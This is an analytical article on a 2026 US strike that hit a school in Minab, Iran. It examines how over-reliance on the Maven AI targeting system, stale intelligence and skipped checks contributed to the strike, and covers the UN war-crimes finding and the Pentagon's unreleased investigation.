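Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says that people failed to recognise changes in satellite images and missed public information about the school, and that AI would have been unlikely to make that mistake because it can process far more material. That may be true of a system told to look for signs of civilian use. But the US military had a powerful AI system available, and it didn't prevent the strike.

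Bloomberg later reported that Pentagon investigators had found that over-reliance on AI contributed to the attack, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. Some personnel had expected Maven to flag inconsistent or outdated information. When it flagged nothing, they apparently assumed the target was sound. This would be automation bias in the form of an omission. It is consistent with the earlier statements that AI didn't cause the original error, since the mistake was in the database before Maven processed it.

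Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. The first claim is reasonable, since the Defense Intelligence Agency keeps the records. The second is true of the public evidence, but most of the evidence that could settle the question is secret.

If both Palantir and the officials Bloomberg cited are right, the staff thought the software was checking for stale intelligence, while Palantir thought that was the staff's job. Software can work as designed and still contribute to an error in this way. Training or the screen should have shown operators which checks Maven did not make.

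Just Security suggests that Maven may have made the old label look more trustworthy than it was by presenting it with "a false aura of analytical confidence". To check this, investigators would need Maven's logs to find out whether it only displayed the site, moved it up the list or recommended a weapon for it, and whether it showed the record's age beside the site. None of this is public. The officials quoted so far also have reasons to shift blame, toward people if they depend on Maven and toward the software if they are officers under investigation.

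### Which check could have stopped the strike

Several normal safeguards start from the classification in the target folder, so they would probably have failed even if staff had carried them out properly.

| Check | What reportedly happened | Would it have caught the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Linking the 2019 note to the main database | There was no link | Very probably, if someone had acted on the note |
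| Rechecking records with an age alert | Commanders set the alerts aside | Probably, with recent images |
| Target vetting | Unclear | Only if the vetters went beyond the database |
| Legal review | Lawyers reviewed the target | Unlikely, since the folder described a naval facility |
| Collateral damage estimate | No public account | Unlikely, since it normally leaves out people inside a military target |
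| Civilian-harm team | Did not review the site | Possibly |
| Web search of the site | No sign that anyone made one | Probably |

Target vetting was designed to catch this kind of error. Central Command reviewed targets before the campaign, but nobody has said publicly whether it requested vetting for this one. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. If vetting did take place, the analysts may have compared the folder with the database it came from, and the two would have matched. Extra reviewers would have helped little if they all relied on the same database entry.

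Of the possible remedies, linking the databases would have worked earliest. Newser reports that, under US procedures, a site flagged as a school should have come off Central Command's target list, and that targets should be checked again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. But linking the databases helps only if an analyst has noticed the change and recorded it, and other sites on the list may have had no such record.

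A compulsory recheck of old records would have covered those sites as well. The system reportedly already had the alert, so the missing part was a rule blocking approval on an outdated record until someone has looked at a recent image and searched public sources. The analyst should do both without first seeing the old label. This would cause delay, and a commander might reasonably refuse to wait when a launcher is about to fire. That argument is hard to make for a building that had stood in the same place for more than a decade, unless the reported tip about a senior commander was urgent. Even then, the tip would have been a reason to look at the site again.

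Human Rights Watch's *Iran* similarly argues that reliance on outdated information suggests a breakdown of the safeguards US forces had built up in recent years. These safeguards included several intelligence sources, teams to advise on the civilian environment, and confirmation that a target was lawful. Human Rights Watch also calls for Congress to hold a hearing on how the military identifies targets, including the role of AI.

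### The checks Palantir added afterwards

After the strike, Palantir reportedly developed new functions for Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. They look for information that could disqualify the target and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. Some targeting experts suggest a check that would compare target records with public services such as Google Maps and send any discrepancies to a person.

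This change is sensible because Maven's public demonstrations concentrated on finding targets and choosing how to strike them, while the new functions look for reasons not to strike. At Minab, checking the target against the school's website or a business directory could have been enough to find one.

However, the functions can find only information that the software can access. If the tool containing the 2019 note is still separate from the system, the functions will miss another note like it. There may also be no public information about a small clinic, or about a warehouse where families have just taken shelter. Staff also still have to act on a warning, and commanders reportedly did not act on the alerts already in the targeting platform.

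The rate of false alarms will affect whether staff take warnings seriously. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains 10 that have become civilian sites. A check that finds 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990 would produce about 58 warnings, of which roughly one in seven would be correct. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take about 29 hours, which is very little compared with the harm the check could prevent. On a list of 5,000 with the same proportions, the review would take about 145 hours, and staff in a hurry might dismiss warnings because most of the earlier ones had been false.

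Two of the 10 civilian sites would still pass without a warning. If operators treat the absence of a warning as proof that the target is sound, they will repeat the mistake that officials describe in Bloomberg's report, this time with more confidence because the software now checks for such errors.

No test results for the new functions are public. A good test would mix sites known to have changed use with ordinary military sites, withhold the corrections, and count how many of the changed sites the software finds. It would have to include sites other than Minab, because the developers already know the answer there. A second stage should give the software's warnings to officers working at wartime speed and count how many wrong targets they remove.

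### The UN mission's conclusion and the US reply

In a report published on 17 September 2026, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission concluded that the US acted "wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness" (quoted in Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). It considered the failure to identify the school worse than negligence because the US was aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building.

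In law, a precise missile strike can be indiscriminate if the attacker has not established what the building is, because the term includes attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective.

Just Security, writing before CNN's report about the ignored alerts, was more cautious. It thought the failure to verify the target violated the law of war but doubted that it was a war crime under the Rome Statute, because the International Criminal Court's treaty generally requires intent and knowledge. It thought a US military prosecution for dereliction of duty was more realistic, since prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school. Human Rights Watch, like the UN mission, holds that recklessness can be enough for a war crime.

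This disagreement is partly about the law and partly about what the commanders knew. CNN's account, if accurate, strengthens the case for recklessness, although the alerts reportedly concerned the age of the data and did not identify the school. A commander might not know that any particular building was civilian but still know that the list as a whole was dangerous. For example, if 500 records are old and each has a 1% chance of describing a building that is now civilian, the chance that at least one does is over 99%. It is much less clear whether such knowledge makes an officer criminally responsible for one particular strike.

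The mission interviewed 73 people for its whole report, which also covers Iran's violent suppression of protests. Besides these interviews, it used satellite images, videos, photographs, munitions analysis and official Iranian statements. This material is good evidence of what the missiles hit but weaker evidence of what officers at Central Command knew beforehand. The Pentagon's own inquiry should be able to find out much more about what they knew.

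The US government rejected the findings. White House spokesperson Anna Kelly accused the Human Rights Council of "spouting unserious nonsense" and said only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said the US had withdrawn from the council and gave its report no credibility. Neither the White House nor the State Department disputed a particular fact about the school in the statements quoted in Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission's report isn't legally binding, though courts could eventually use its evidence. The mission called on the US to compensate the victims fully and ensure such acts do not happen again, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

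### The Pentagon report

The US military finished the first two stages of its damage assessment within a week of the strike, and they indicated that US forces had hit the school. In the third stage, Defense Intelligence Agency analysts would normally review all the relevant images and other intelligence. Nobody had ordered that stage as of early July, Cohen reported in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* for CNN. One of Cohen's sources attributed this to "damage control", because a similar assessment a year earlier had contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. A US official replied that a separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage.

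That investigation went to Central Command in April. According to Cohen's sources, the command let only a handful of officers see the findings from the interviews, even though US forces were still striking Iran. Staff preparing new targets from the same databases could have used them immediately.

As of mid-October 2026, the Pentagon had not released the report. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. Officials described the investigation as nearly complete for several months, while the Pentagon formally said it was still going on.

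More than 70 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth on 8 October asking for answers about civilian casualties in Iran. Both chambers' drafts of the unfinished defence bill contain provisions to force the report's release. The House version would require the Pentagon to send the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, so the 30 days would not begin while the Pentagon calls the investigation ongoing.
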